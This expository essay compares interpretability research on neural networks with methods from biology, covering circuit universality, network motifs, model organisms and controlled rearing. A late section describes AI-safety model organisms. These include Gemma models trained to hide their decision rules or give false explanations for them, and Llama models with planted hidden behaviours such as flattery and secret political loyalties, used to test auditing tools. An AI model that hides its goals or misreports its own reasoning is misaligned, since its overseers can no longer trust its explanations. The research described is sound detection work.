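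*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt without changing its weights. More recent interventions support this for simple patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models made-up token sequences to learn from the prompt. Removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions to chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way to do the task.

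Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, offer a reason why separate training runs keep producing this circuit. They studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and proved that training could move its weights in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, just three of these accounted for the formation of the induction head, and the time it took to form grew with the square of the input length. The weights of real models can move in far more directions, but the result suggests that training has a short and simple route to an induction head.

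### The same method with different parts

A network's method can also stay the same while the parts that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained on 300 billion tokens. In one task, a model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The important kinds of attention head appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. For instance, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models.

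Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model continued to perform well. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the circuit contributed to the answer and found that the overall procedure stayed stable throughout. The procedure was similar in the larger models, although their circuits included heads that detect repeated names and the smallest model's did not. Heads that suppress repeated words helped the Pythia models, but earlier researchers had found that they hurt performance on this task in a different model, so the same type of head doesn't always do the same job.

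All the Pythia models learned from the same data, and the tasks were simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks may have a wider variety of solutions.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied this variety more precisely by using tiny networks whose method they could work out almost completely. The networks had to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Adding hours on a clock is a simpler case. A network can represent each hour as a rotation, apply one rotation after the other, and pick the hour that matches the result.

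One network might represent each hour as a turn of 30 degrees. To add 4 and 10, it combines 120 and 300 degrees and gets 60, its angle for 2 o'clock. Another might use a turn of 150 degrees for each hour. It combines 240 and 60 degrees and gets 300, its angle for 2 o'clock. Both networks use the same method and give the same answer, but they have different features.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in networks of two designs trained on seven groups. All of the networks used a general version of the rotation method, with matrices in place of rotations. But when the researchers trained 50 networks on the reordering task from different random weights, the networks learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of them. They usually learned the simplest set first, but did not always learn simpler sets over more complex ones. The researchers call this evidence for weak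 universality, in which networks share principles, and against strong universality, in which they have identical features and circuits.

"A Toy Model of Universality" suggests that a periodic table may still be possible. For each group, mathematics provides a finite list of suitable sets of matrices, and every network in the study used sets from that list. With such a table, researchers would know what they might find in a new network, but they would still have to check which entries it used. Nobody has such a list for language, so it is hard to tell whether a missing feature is absent or just takes an uncatalogued form.

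### A possible match in the mouse

If networks trained in different ways arrive at the same features because those features are useful for seeing, animals might have them too. Neuroscientists already knew of edge detectors in the visual cortex and believed that it has curve detectors, so finding these in artificial networks did not lead to a new prediction about brains. Olah and colleagues thought it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if researchers found a feature in an artificial network that biologists had not known about, and biologists then found it in an animal. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

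Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, report cells with similar preferences. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of neurons in the first cortical area that handles vision, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to synthesise 20 images for each neuron, as different from one another as possible, that should each produce at least 85 per cent of its strongest response. When they showed such images to the same mice the next day, the responses of 500 tested neurons averaged 75 per cent of the response to the single best image, fairly close to the prediction.

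Many neurons required a particular pattern in one part of the visual area they covered but responded to any patch of a certain texture in the other part. About three-quarters preferred finer detail in the textured part. The researchers also gave the predictive network artificial scenes in which stripes of varying width and angle filled an object and its background. Nearly all the modelled mouse neurons responded most to a boundary between object and background, and for 78 per cent the preferred boundary included a change in stripe width. Simulations of the classic textbook cell types mostly preferred uniform stripes.

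Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, says in a University of Göttingen press release that these are the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors appear to serve the same purpose.

Ding and colleagues searched for whatever patterns the neurons would tolerate, without setting out to test the prediction, and compared their findings with artificial networks when discussing the results. The similarity is more striking because the search did not assume it, but nobody had specified in advance how close a match would have to be. The two groups were also not entirely separate, since Olah and colleagues had thanked Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, for discussing links between their work and neuroscience.

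The match is also incomplete. InceptionV1's detectors respond to fine texture in general on one side and coarse texture on the other, whereas the mouse neurons respond to a specific pattern on one side. The researchers ran the stripe test only on the predictive network, which is itself a convolutional network and might share some of InceptionV1's biases. They did check that changing the network's design produced similar images, and the mice's own responses confirmed the two-part structure. But they have not shown that the mouse builds these cells from separate inputs for fine and coarse texture, as InceptionV1 does, so for now the resemblance is between features, not circuits.

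## Recurring circuit patterns and how biology tests for them

Two networks with different features may still connect them in similar ways. Olah and colleagues called such a recurring, abstract pattern a circuit motif. They thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding a motif helps researchers understand every circuit that contains it. The idea comes from systems biology, which studies how genes, proteins and cells work together as networks. Systems biologists call a recurring pattern a motif only after checking that it occurs more often than expected by chance.

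### Counting patterns against a random baseline

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, treated each network as a set of nodes joined by arrows. In a gene regulation network, the nodes are genes, and an arrow from X to Y means that X produces a protein that controls Y. There are 13 ways to wire up three connected nodes. One of them is the feedforward loop, in which X affects Z both directly and through Y:

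X → Y, Y → Z, X → Z

A raw count of these loops means little, because a network with a few highly connected nodes will contain many of them by accident. Milo and colleagues therefore compared each real network with 1,000 randomised versions, in which every node kept its number of incoming and outgoing arrows. To make such a version, one can pick two arrows, U → V and X → Y, swap their ends to get U → Y and X → V, and repeat this thousands of times. The Z-score then measures how far the real count is from the random ones:

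Z = (real count − mean random count) / standard deviation of random counts

The network for the bacterium *E. coli* had 424 nodes, 519 arrows and 40 feedforward loops. The randomised versions averaged 7 of these loops, with a standard deviation of 3, so Z = (40 − 7) / 3 = 11. The published score is 10 because the printed figures are rounded.

| Network | Feedforward loops | In randomised versions | Z |
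|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Gene regulation in yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| An electronic logic chip | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

The worm's network has three times as many loops as the bacterium's but a much lower score, because randomised versions of the worm's network also contain many. In food webs, where an arrow runs from predator to prey, the loop was rarer than expected.

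Milo and colleagues also found that the bi-fan, in which X and Y each connect to both Z and W, was a motif in the gene and neuron networks. For four-node patterns, they used a stricter baseline that also kept the number of every three-node pattern the same, so that a larger pattern wouldn't qualify merely because it contained a common smaller one.

### What a feedforward loop does for a cell

A feedforward loop is coherent if its direct and indirect routes push Z in the same direction. *E. coli* uses a coherent loop to control the genes for digesting the sugar arabinose. A protein called Crp activates both these genes and the gene for a second protein, AraC. The digestion genes need both proteins.

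This arrangement can filter out brief signals, because the second protein takes time to build up. Suppose its level after X becomes active is Y = 1 − e^(−t), with t measured in protein lifetimes, and Z needs a level of at least 0.5. Y reaches 0.5 when t is about 0.69, so a signal that lasts 0.5 lifetimes never turns Z on, while one that lasts 2 lifetimes turns it on after a short delay. Z needs X as well as Y, so its production stops as soon as the signal ends, and the cell doesn't waste resources making more.

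Milo and colleagues suggested that the worm's loops might work similarly, since many of them start with sensory neurons, which receive noisy input.

### The dispute over the baseline

A high Z-score shows only that a network differs from the particular random networks used for comparison, not why it differs. In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) argued that biologists were too quick to treat motifs as patterns that evolution had selected for their functions.

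The worm's neurons, for example, connect mainly to their neighbours, but the randomised networks ignored distance. To see whether this mattered, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, favouring nearby nodes. Like the worm's network, this one had significantly more feedforward loops and bi-fans than its randomised versions, although nothing had selected for either pattern. Triangles such as the feedforward loop are common in this kind of network because two nodes close to a third are usually close to each other.

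They also grew networks by adding one node at a time and connecting it preferentially to nodes that already had many connections. Feedforward loops were overrepresented when every arrow ran from an older node to a newer one, and underrepresented when the arrows had random directions. So a rule about which way arrows point can create an apparent motif or remove one.

Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) published a response in the same issue of *Science*, but the dispute continued. *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* reports that common patterns are about as frequent in several large biological networks as in corresponding random ones. However, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, cite an analysis that took physical distance into account and still found the bi-fan to be the most prevalent motif in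 *E. coli* and yeast. At least some motifs may therefore still be more frequent than expected under a stricter baseline.

Motifs also overlap, which inflates their counts. Two genes that control the same n targets form n(n − 1)/2 bi-fans, so ten shared targets produce 45 of them. *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* found that 442 groups of this kind accounted for 68 per cent of all the bi-fans in a yeast network. Most of the network's many thousands of bi-fans therefore belonged to a few hundred dense clusters and had not arisen separately. Milo and colleagues had partly guarded against this by requiring a motif to occur at least four times with no nodes in common.

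### Patterns named in trained networks

Gabriel Goh, one of the *Zoom In* researchers, found the first pattern that the team came to call a motif, in which a neuron specialises by using negative weights to subtract the cases it should ignore. For instance, a neuron could detect animals other than dogs by combining a positive weight from an animal detector with a negative weight from a dog detector.

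**Equivariance** occurs when a network contains one circuit in several rotated copies, as with the curve detectors. If R turns an image through an angle φ, and a_θ is the activation of the neuron that prefers orientation θ, then:

a_(θ+φ)(R x) = a_θ(x)

In words, turning the image passes the activation on to the next neuron in the family.

**Union over cases** is the pattern in the dog-head circuit. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately, then combines them. If l and r are the early evidence for each direction, a simplified version is:

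left = ReLU(l − r)
right = ReLU(r − l)
head = left + right

The circuit outputs 1 for a head facing in either direction. It outputs 0 when the evidence for both directions is equal, because the two pathways inhibit each other. Olah and colleagues note that the circuit therefore behaves a little like an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Lindsey and colleagues found more patterns in their attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One is the **default circuit**, in which the context alone activates a feature and contrary evidence turns it off. For example, the "can't answer" features are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. Features for unfamiliar names also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. The researchers report several default circuits, but both of these examples come from their study of hallucination, so it is unclear how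 widespread the pattern is.

Lindsey and colleagues also noticed that one feature often influences another by several routes of different lengths. In the Dallas graph, "Texas" promotes "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin". They identified this as a coherent feedforward loop, citing Uri Alon's classification of motifs. A less well understood pattern involves features in the model's late layers that are active just before a likely word but make that word less probable. One of these makes "Austin" less likely while the "say Austin" features promote it. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know why they are so common.

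Both teams noticed these patterns while tracing circuits and did not check whether they occur more often than in randomised networks. Milo and colleagues' method records which nodes connect, so biologists can use it to count patterns such as the feedforward loop. It would not apply to some of the patterns the teams found, such as equivariance, which depends on how the weights are arranged in space. Testing for equivariance would require a different comparison, such as shuffling the positions within each grid of weights and checking how often rotated copies still appear.

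### Counting loops in attribution graphs

*Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, a post written for the forum LessWrong, reports such a count for 99 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. It compared each graph with 1,000 randomised versions. Feedforward loops were overrepresented in all 99 graphs, with an average Z-score of 25.7. Simple chains, in which A influences B and B influences C, were overrepresented in 97 per cent. (LessWrong rejected the post automatically under its rule against text that relies heavily on language models, which says nothing about whether the counts are right.)

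These scores are hard to interpret because a network's design affects how many feedforward loops it can contain. A network in which each layer connects only to the next can't contain any, because every loop needs a connection that skips a layer. In a transformer, any feature can influence any later layer through the residual stream, so a direct connection can bypass almost any intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues add that cross-layer transcoders make these long connections much more prominent.

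Even with shortcuts allowed, the fixed direction of processing produces extra feedforward loops. Three nodes joined in a triangle have eight possible combinations of arrow directions. Six are feedforward loops, and two are cycles, in which the arrows lead back to where they started. If every arrow has to run from an earlier node to a later one, cycles are impossible and every triangle is a feedforward loop.

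One graph in the post, for a harmful request that the model refuses, has 69 nodes and 876 edges. Placing that many edges at random, in either direction, would produce about 1,100 feedforward loops and 370 cycles on average. If the nodes had a fixed order and every edge ran forwards, random placement would produce about 2,700 feedforward loops and no cycles. These estimates use no information about the model's reasoning. A random baseline that also preserved each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges would narrow the gap between them, because early nodes have mostly outgoing edges and late nodes mostly incoming ones, but it might not close the gap.

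The post's results suggest that at least some of its randomised graphs broke the layer order, although it says that all their edges pointed from earlier to later layers. It reports that cycles and two-way connections were much rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones, with average Z-scores of −15 to −17 for several patterns that contain two-way connections. Random graphs whose edges all point forwards can't contain either. An unknown part of the 25.7 therefore probably reflects the layer order itself.

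The same problem affects the post's finding that the mix of patterns was similar across nine kinds of task, from arithmetic to creative writing. The models may have a common wiring plan for all these tasks, but their shared layering could also explain the similarity. The post also compared three models on a single prompt and found similar results, which are ambiguous for the same reason.

### What a fair count would require

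*A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission on applying network neuroscience methods to transformers, recommends that a random baseline preserve the architecture, the density of connections, each node's number of connections, and the order of the layers. One way to meet most of these conditions is to swap the ends of two edges only if both edges link the same pair of layers. An edge from layer 3 to layer 7 would then be replaced by another between the same layers, and no cycle could form.

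The submission reports no experiments, but it does say what would count against its proposals. For example, it proposes that motif scores might group fine-tuned models by how they behave. This proposal would fail if the differences between the models' scores disappeared under a properly matched baseline. For a first experiment on graphs of attention heads, the submission suggests testing whether a network statistic predicts the effects of new interventions better than a count of components. A positive result would be more useful than a high Z-score, because it would show that the pattern is informative about the model's behaviour.

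Which motif scores highest can also depend partly on how researchers build the graph. The LessWrong post compared graphs of Haiku on the same 21 prompts, built either with cross-layer transcoders or with a separate transcoder for each layer. Feedforward loops had the highest normalised score in all 21 graphs from the separate transcoders, but chains scored higher than feedforward loops in 13 of the 21 graphs from the cross-layer transcoders.

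Overlap is likely to be a problem here too, because transcoders often split one concept into several features. If each of four "Dallas" features connects to each of five "Texas" features, and all nine connect to "Austin", the graph contains 4 × 5 = 20 feedforward loops, each made of the two-step route and its shortcut. Researchers who group the features into supernodes would count one. Milo and colleagues' requirement that a motif occur with completely separate sets of nodes would remove only some of the duplication, because features for the same concept are separate nodes.

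A motif count also depends on which features researchers trace. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examined a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. To avoid favouring features that already had interesting labels, the study switched off all 4,065 sufficiently active features in one layer, one at a time, and measured the effects on later layers. It found about 1.39 million significant connections, an average of 343 per feature. An earlier study had traced 30 selected features and found 52,116 connections, or more than 1,700 per feature. If the two studies counted in the same way, the selected features had about five times as many connections as the average feature, and a motif count based on them would have described an unusual part of the network.

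Researchers can also measure recurrence by grouping whole circuits instead of counting small patterns. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every correctly answered prompt in the "John gave a drink to" task. In three language models, it found no single circuit for the task. The circuits changed systematically with the structure of the prompt and fell into groups. Grouping whole circuits shows which prompts a model handles in similar ways, without assuming that the important pattern has only three or four parts. But it can't show that a shared pattern is more common than expected by chance, so a random baseline is still needed.

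### Whether the wiring reveals the function

Even if a properly matched baseline confirmed a motif, researchers would still need to find out what it does. Ingram and colleagues simulated five versions of the bi-fan, based on examples in yeast, using about 30 equations for the production and binding of molecules. They found no characteristic behaviour. In one version, each output had one activating and one repressing input, and the circuit passed its two inputs through. In two others, both inputs activated both outputs, but one version required both inputs and the other needed only one. These two would look the same even in a diagram that marked each connection as positive or negative.

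The same thing can happen with a single artificial neuron. Suppose its two inputs, x and y, are each 0 or 1:

ReLU(x + y − 1.5) is active only if both inputs are 1
ReLU(x + y − 0.5) is active if either input is 1

The connections and weights are identical, and only the bias differs. This is a smaller problem for interpretability than for biology. Ingram and colleagues point out that biologists need reaction rates to predict what a motif does, and that these are difficult to measure. Researchers with access to a network's parameters can read the weights and biases directly.

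Some evidence also suggests that wiring limits what a circuit can do, even if it doesn't determine it. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* argues that patterns which tend to be stable are more likely to become common. Feedforward loops are stable, while three-node feedback loops are prone to instability and oscillation. The feedforward loop has eight versions, which differ in which connections are positive and which are negative. All eight are equally stable, but only two are abundant in *E. coli* and yeast, so stability can't be the whole explanation. The stability argument also applies poorly to transformers, because processing within a single pass only runs forwards and has no feedback loops.

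The loops in attribution graphs also differ from a cell's feedforward loops in timing and in how they combine inputs. The LessWrong post suggests that they might filter signals as the biological ones do, but leaves the question open. In a cell, the loop filters out brief signals because the indirect route is slow and the target needs both inputs. During a single pass through the model, each feature takes one value at each position in the text, so there is no brief signal to filter out. When both routes lead to the score for "Austin", their contributions are added, so either can raise the score on its own.

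A loop in a model could still act as a check if it ended at a feature whose threshold was too high for either route to reach alone. It could instead act as a backup, with one route being enough if the other fails. To tell which, researchers would have to block each route separately in the model itself and see whether the target feature stayed active.

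## Choosing which networks to study

Most findings about circuits come from a few networks, including InceptionV1, GPT-2, Gemma and Claude, which researchers did not choose to be representative. Biologists similarly know far more about fruit flies, mice and the worm *C. elegans* than about most other species, and they have long argued about which species to study and how widely the findings apply.

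### Convenient animals and model organisms

In 1929, the physiologist August Krogh wrote that for many problems there is some animal "on which it can be most conveniently studied". Biologists call this Krogh's principle. Krogh worked on breathing in tortoises with Christian Bohr, who chose them because their windpipe branches high in the neck, making it easier to study each lung separately. Later researchers measured nerve signals in squid, which have unusually large nerve fibres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that such animals often have extreme features that make one mechanism accessible, but are usually a poor basis for generalising.

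Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, argue that only some laboratory species are model organisms. For each of these, researchers breed a standard strain with as little variation as possible. They share specimens, data and techniques through stock centres and databases. They also try to understand the whole organism, from its genes to its development and physiology, and expect much of what they learn to hold for many other species.

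Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish an organism's target, the phenomenon that researchers use it to study, from its scope, the range of organisms to which they expect the findings to apply. When physiologists study a frog's lungs to learn how mammals breathe, respiration is the target and mammals are the scope. Findings can hold across a wide scope. For example, biologists identified genes that control programmed cell death in *C. elegans* and later found corresponding genes in humans.

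The traits that make a species convenient to study, such as a small body and a short life cycle, don't make it typical. *C. elegans* and the fruit fly are both highly specialised, and many of their genes differ considerably from the mammalian versions. Standardisation can make laboratory animals even less representative. Mice from very controlled conditions can be a poor guide to human patients, so some medical researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again.

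Funding and shared resources also favour species that are already popular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an internal study by the US National Institutes of Health found that applications for projects on model organisms won grants at a higher rate than applications overall. Yet an analysis of more than 800,000 publications found that the share using model organisms fell from about 27 per cent in the 1980s to about 21 per cent in the 2010s. Model organisms cover only a small part of the tree of life.

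### The networks researchers use

Networks are easier to standardise and share than animals. Everyone who downloads GPT-2 gets the same weights, and Neuronpedia is a public database for many models. It is less clear whether one network can represent others. Ankeny and Leonelli doubted that the idea of a model organism could extend to non-living things, which have no genes or evolutionary history. Biologists can expect related species to share mechanisms because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Two language models may have similar designs, training data and training algorithms, but this is a weaker reason to expect shared mechanisms. The evidence on whether findings transfer between networks is mixed.

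| Network | Access | Cost of experiments | Ready-made tools | Resemblance to current systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Open weights | Very low | Neuron families, synthesised images | Low: a 2014 image classifier |
| One-layer and toy transformers | Complete, including retraining | Very low | Few, but few are needed | Very low |
| GPT-2 small | Open weights | Very low | Many dictionaries and published circuits | Low: a 2019 model with no chat training |
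| Pythia | Open weights, training data and checkpoints | Low to moderate | Some dictionaries | Limited: no chat training |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | Open weights | Low to high, depending on size | Dictionaries for every layer | Moderate: includes chat models |
| Claude | Weights private to Anthropic | High | Private dictionaries and transcoders | Very high, though published studies often cover older versions |

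Toy transformers fit Krogh's principle best. Researchers can build one to isolate a single phenomenon, such as superposition, and can sometimes work out the full algorithm the model uses. They don't expect it to resemble a chatbot in other respects.

GPT-2 small became a shared subject partly because it can run on a laptop but still write English. The best-known study of it, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), traced how it completes the sentence that Tigges and colleagues also used, in which John gives Mary a drink. The circuit it found uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others make later heads less likely to attend to "John", and the last group copies the remaining name, "Mary". Researchers have since reused the task to test new methods and compare models, which lets them correct one another, as a standard strain does for biologists.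 But an account of one task is far from the integrated account of a whole organism that Ankeny and Leonelli have in mind.

EleutherAI designed Pythia for studying how models develop. The research group trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. To match this, a biologist would need the same embryo preserved at every stage of its development. Researchers have used the checkpoints to track how attention heads take on and lose roles.

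Researchers choose Gemma because others have already built tools for it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a test of interpretability methods, uses Gemma 2 2B because experiments on it are quick and because sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing software are already available for it. This choice is sensible for each project, but every new tool built for Gemma gives the next researcher another reason to use the same model.

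Convenient models may lack the mechanisms people care about. Maar and colleagues saw pronounced effects at the newline in only two open models, both far larger than GPT-2 small. A researcher who had worked only on small models might have concluded that language models don't plan rhymes at the newline. The choice of models is getting wider. In June 2026, Neuronpedia announced a tool for browsing more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models.

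Findings about Claude don't need to generalize to other models as much as findings about GPT-2 do, because people use Claude itself. Anthropic's researchers are more like doctors who study humans directly than biologists who study model organisms. But Claude doesn't meet Ankeny and Leonelli's requirement that a research community share its model organism, because its weights are private.

### Transformers built to be legible

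Researchers can also train a network to be easier to study. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

The models have roughly the same design as GPT-2 and learned from Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited activations, so that about 1 in 4 is nonzero.

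To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with every other part of the network held at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

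The circuit for closing a string has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model closes both. If the list grows to twenty tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit, and the full model made it on long lists.

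Sparse models are more legible, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits legible, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They would instead like to build a series of "interpretable model organisms" with abilities up to the level of GPT-3, and use them to learn which circuit motifs to look for in ordinary models.

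### Do sparse circuits resemble ordinary ones?

That plan depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. The bracket error is some evidence that they do, because dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The dense models may use the same averaging method, but a different method could also fail on those lists.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. Researchers can therefore use the bridges to find directions that affect the dense model's output. But the two models were trained to match, so these results are weak evidence about whether a sparse model trained alone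 would develop the same circuits as a dense one.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention in an existing GPT-2 sparse and compared which heads were important before and after, including on the task with John and Mary. The overlap was limited but reliably above chance. The paper expected this, since it aimed to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways. For someone who wants to learn about the original GPT-2, however, the result is a warning that making a network easier to interpret can change how it computes.

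The extracted circuits may not describe the sparse models correctly. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found that sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, but that the pruning algorithm could also find a circuit for a nonsense task. The task was to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", instead of "he" and "she". The circuit did this with over 95 per cent accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The algorithm had apparently assembled a mechanism that the model didn't use.

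In another test, Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely on sentences with two names of the same gender, though the full model got 81 per cent of these right. Drori attributes this to the pruning rather than to sparse training. He set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values, and he suggests that using averages may give more faithful circuits.

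Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without pruning the model. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. The rules passed for about 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in a sparse model trained on children's stories. They passed for only 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same design as the story model, and 0.4 per cent in the smallest Pythia model. Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to interpret, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short rule that passes the test.

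A legible network can also help researchers test their tools. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. Each MLP layer in their small story-writing model has 8,192 neurons, and at most 8 are active at a time. Automated labels predicted these neurons' activity with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

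The researchers already knew which vector each neuron adds to the residual stream, so they could check whether other methods recovered it. The closest transcoder features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true vectors, compared with 0.47 for the closest sparse autoencoder features. The transcoder had an advantage because these MLP layers have almost exactly the form it assumes, but it still recovered the vectors only approximately.

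### Networks with a planted fault

In AI safety, "model organism" usually means a network that researchers have trained to have a known fault, such as the hidden-goal model in the Haiku study. It resembles a mouse bred to develop a human disease. The network needs to represent one kind of failure, not networks in general. Because the researchers planted the fault, they can check whether a method finds it. With an ordinary network, they can only judge whether an explanation seems plausible and survives further experiments.

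In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each with its own hidden rule for answering yes or no. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depended on only one to four of those facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give no explanation, and others to describe a false rule based on different facts.

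An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. It sometimes also received the output of one interpretability tool. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. When they didn't, the best tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how much the answer would change if the model's representation of each fact changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

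This result is disappointing for the tools behind much of the biological approach. But the ready-made dictionaries came from Gemma before it learned the rules, so they may have lacked suitable features, unlike the transcoder in the hidden-goal study.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. For *AuditBench*, they planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in versions of the model. An AI investigator that could only chat with these versions identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Giving it a tool that generated many varied prompts raised this to 58 per cent, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens again helped little.

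Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder, real cases. That follows only if the planted fault is no harder to find than a natural one, and the training may affect how hard it is to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had damaged their ability to hold an ordinary conversation. They then retrained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, which largely repaired the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so the damage may explain some of its poor performance in *Pando*.

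Other planted faults are probably too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models whose faults were planted by extra training with the original models, and found that simple differences in their activations revealed the subject of that training. The traces were much stronger than those of normal chat training.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of training directly by planting three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often, yet some versions were much easier to diagnose than others. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault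 might arise. They could do this because OLMo 2 1B, one of their two base models, has fully public training data and methods, for which Gemma's ready-made dictionaries would have been no substitute.

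## Retraining networks on altered data to find where features come from

Researchers can add material to a model's training data to plant a quirk, or remove material to see what no longer develops. Biologists run equivalent experiments on animals, called controlled rearing. They remove or alter one kind of experience from birth, keep everything else as normal as possible, and examine the animal's abilities and brain.

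### Kittens, monkeys and chicks

A normal cat's visual cortex has cells that respond to lines at every orientation. Blakemore and Cooper (1970), in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*, kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when each was placed in a cylinder painted with stripes at one orientation. After almost 300 hours of exposure to the stripes, neither kitten had cells that responded to lines perpendicular to the ones it had seen. The cortex had no silent regions and no signs of degeneration, so the cells had apparently changed their preferences instead of dying from lack of use. Of two kittens reared with different stripes, one played with a moving stick only when it was vertical, and the other only when it was horizontal.

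Both kittens had spent long periods in the dark, so darkness alone can't explain why each lacked cells that responded to a different orientation. Hirsch and Spinelli had used an even tighter control, showing vertical stripes to one eye of a kitten and horizontal stripes to the other. In 20 of the 21 cells they reported, the preferred orientation closely matched the stripes shown to the eye that the cell responded to.

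Deprivation can also affect a more complex category, such as faces. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques reared for a year without seeing a face. Their carers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible. Researchers then scanned the monkeys' brains and found no face areas, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places. Even after the monkeys began to see faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of normally reared animals.

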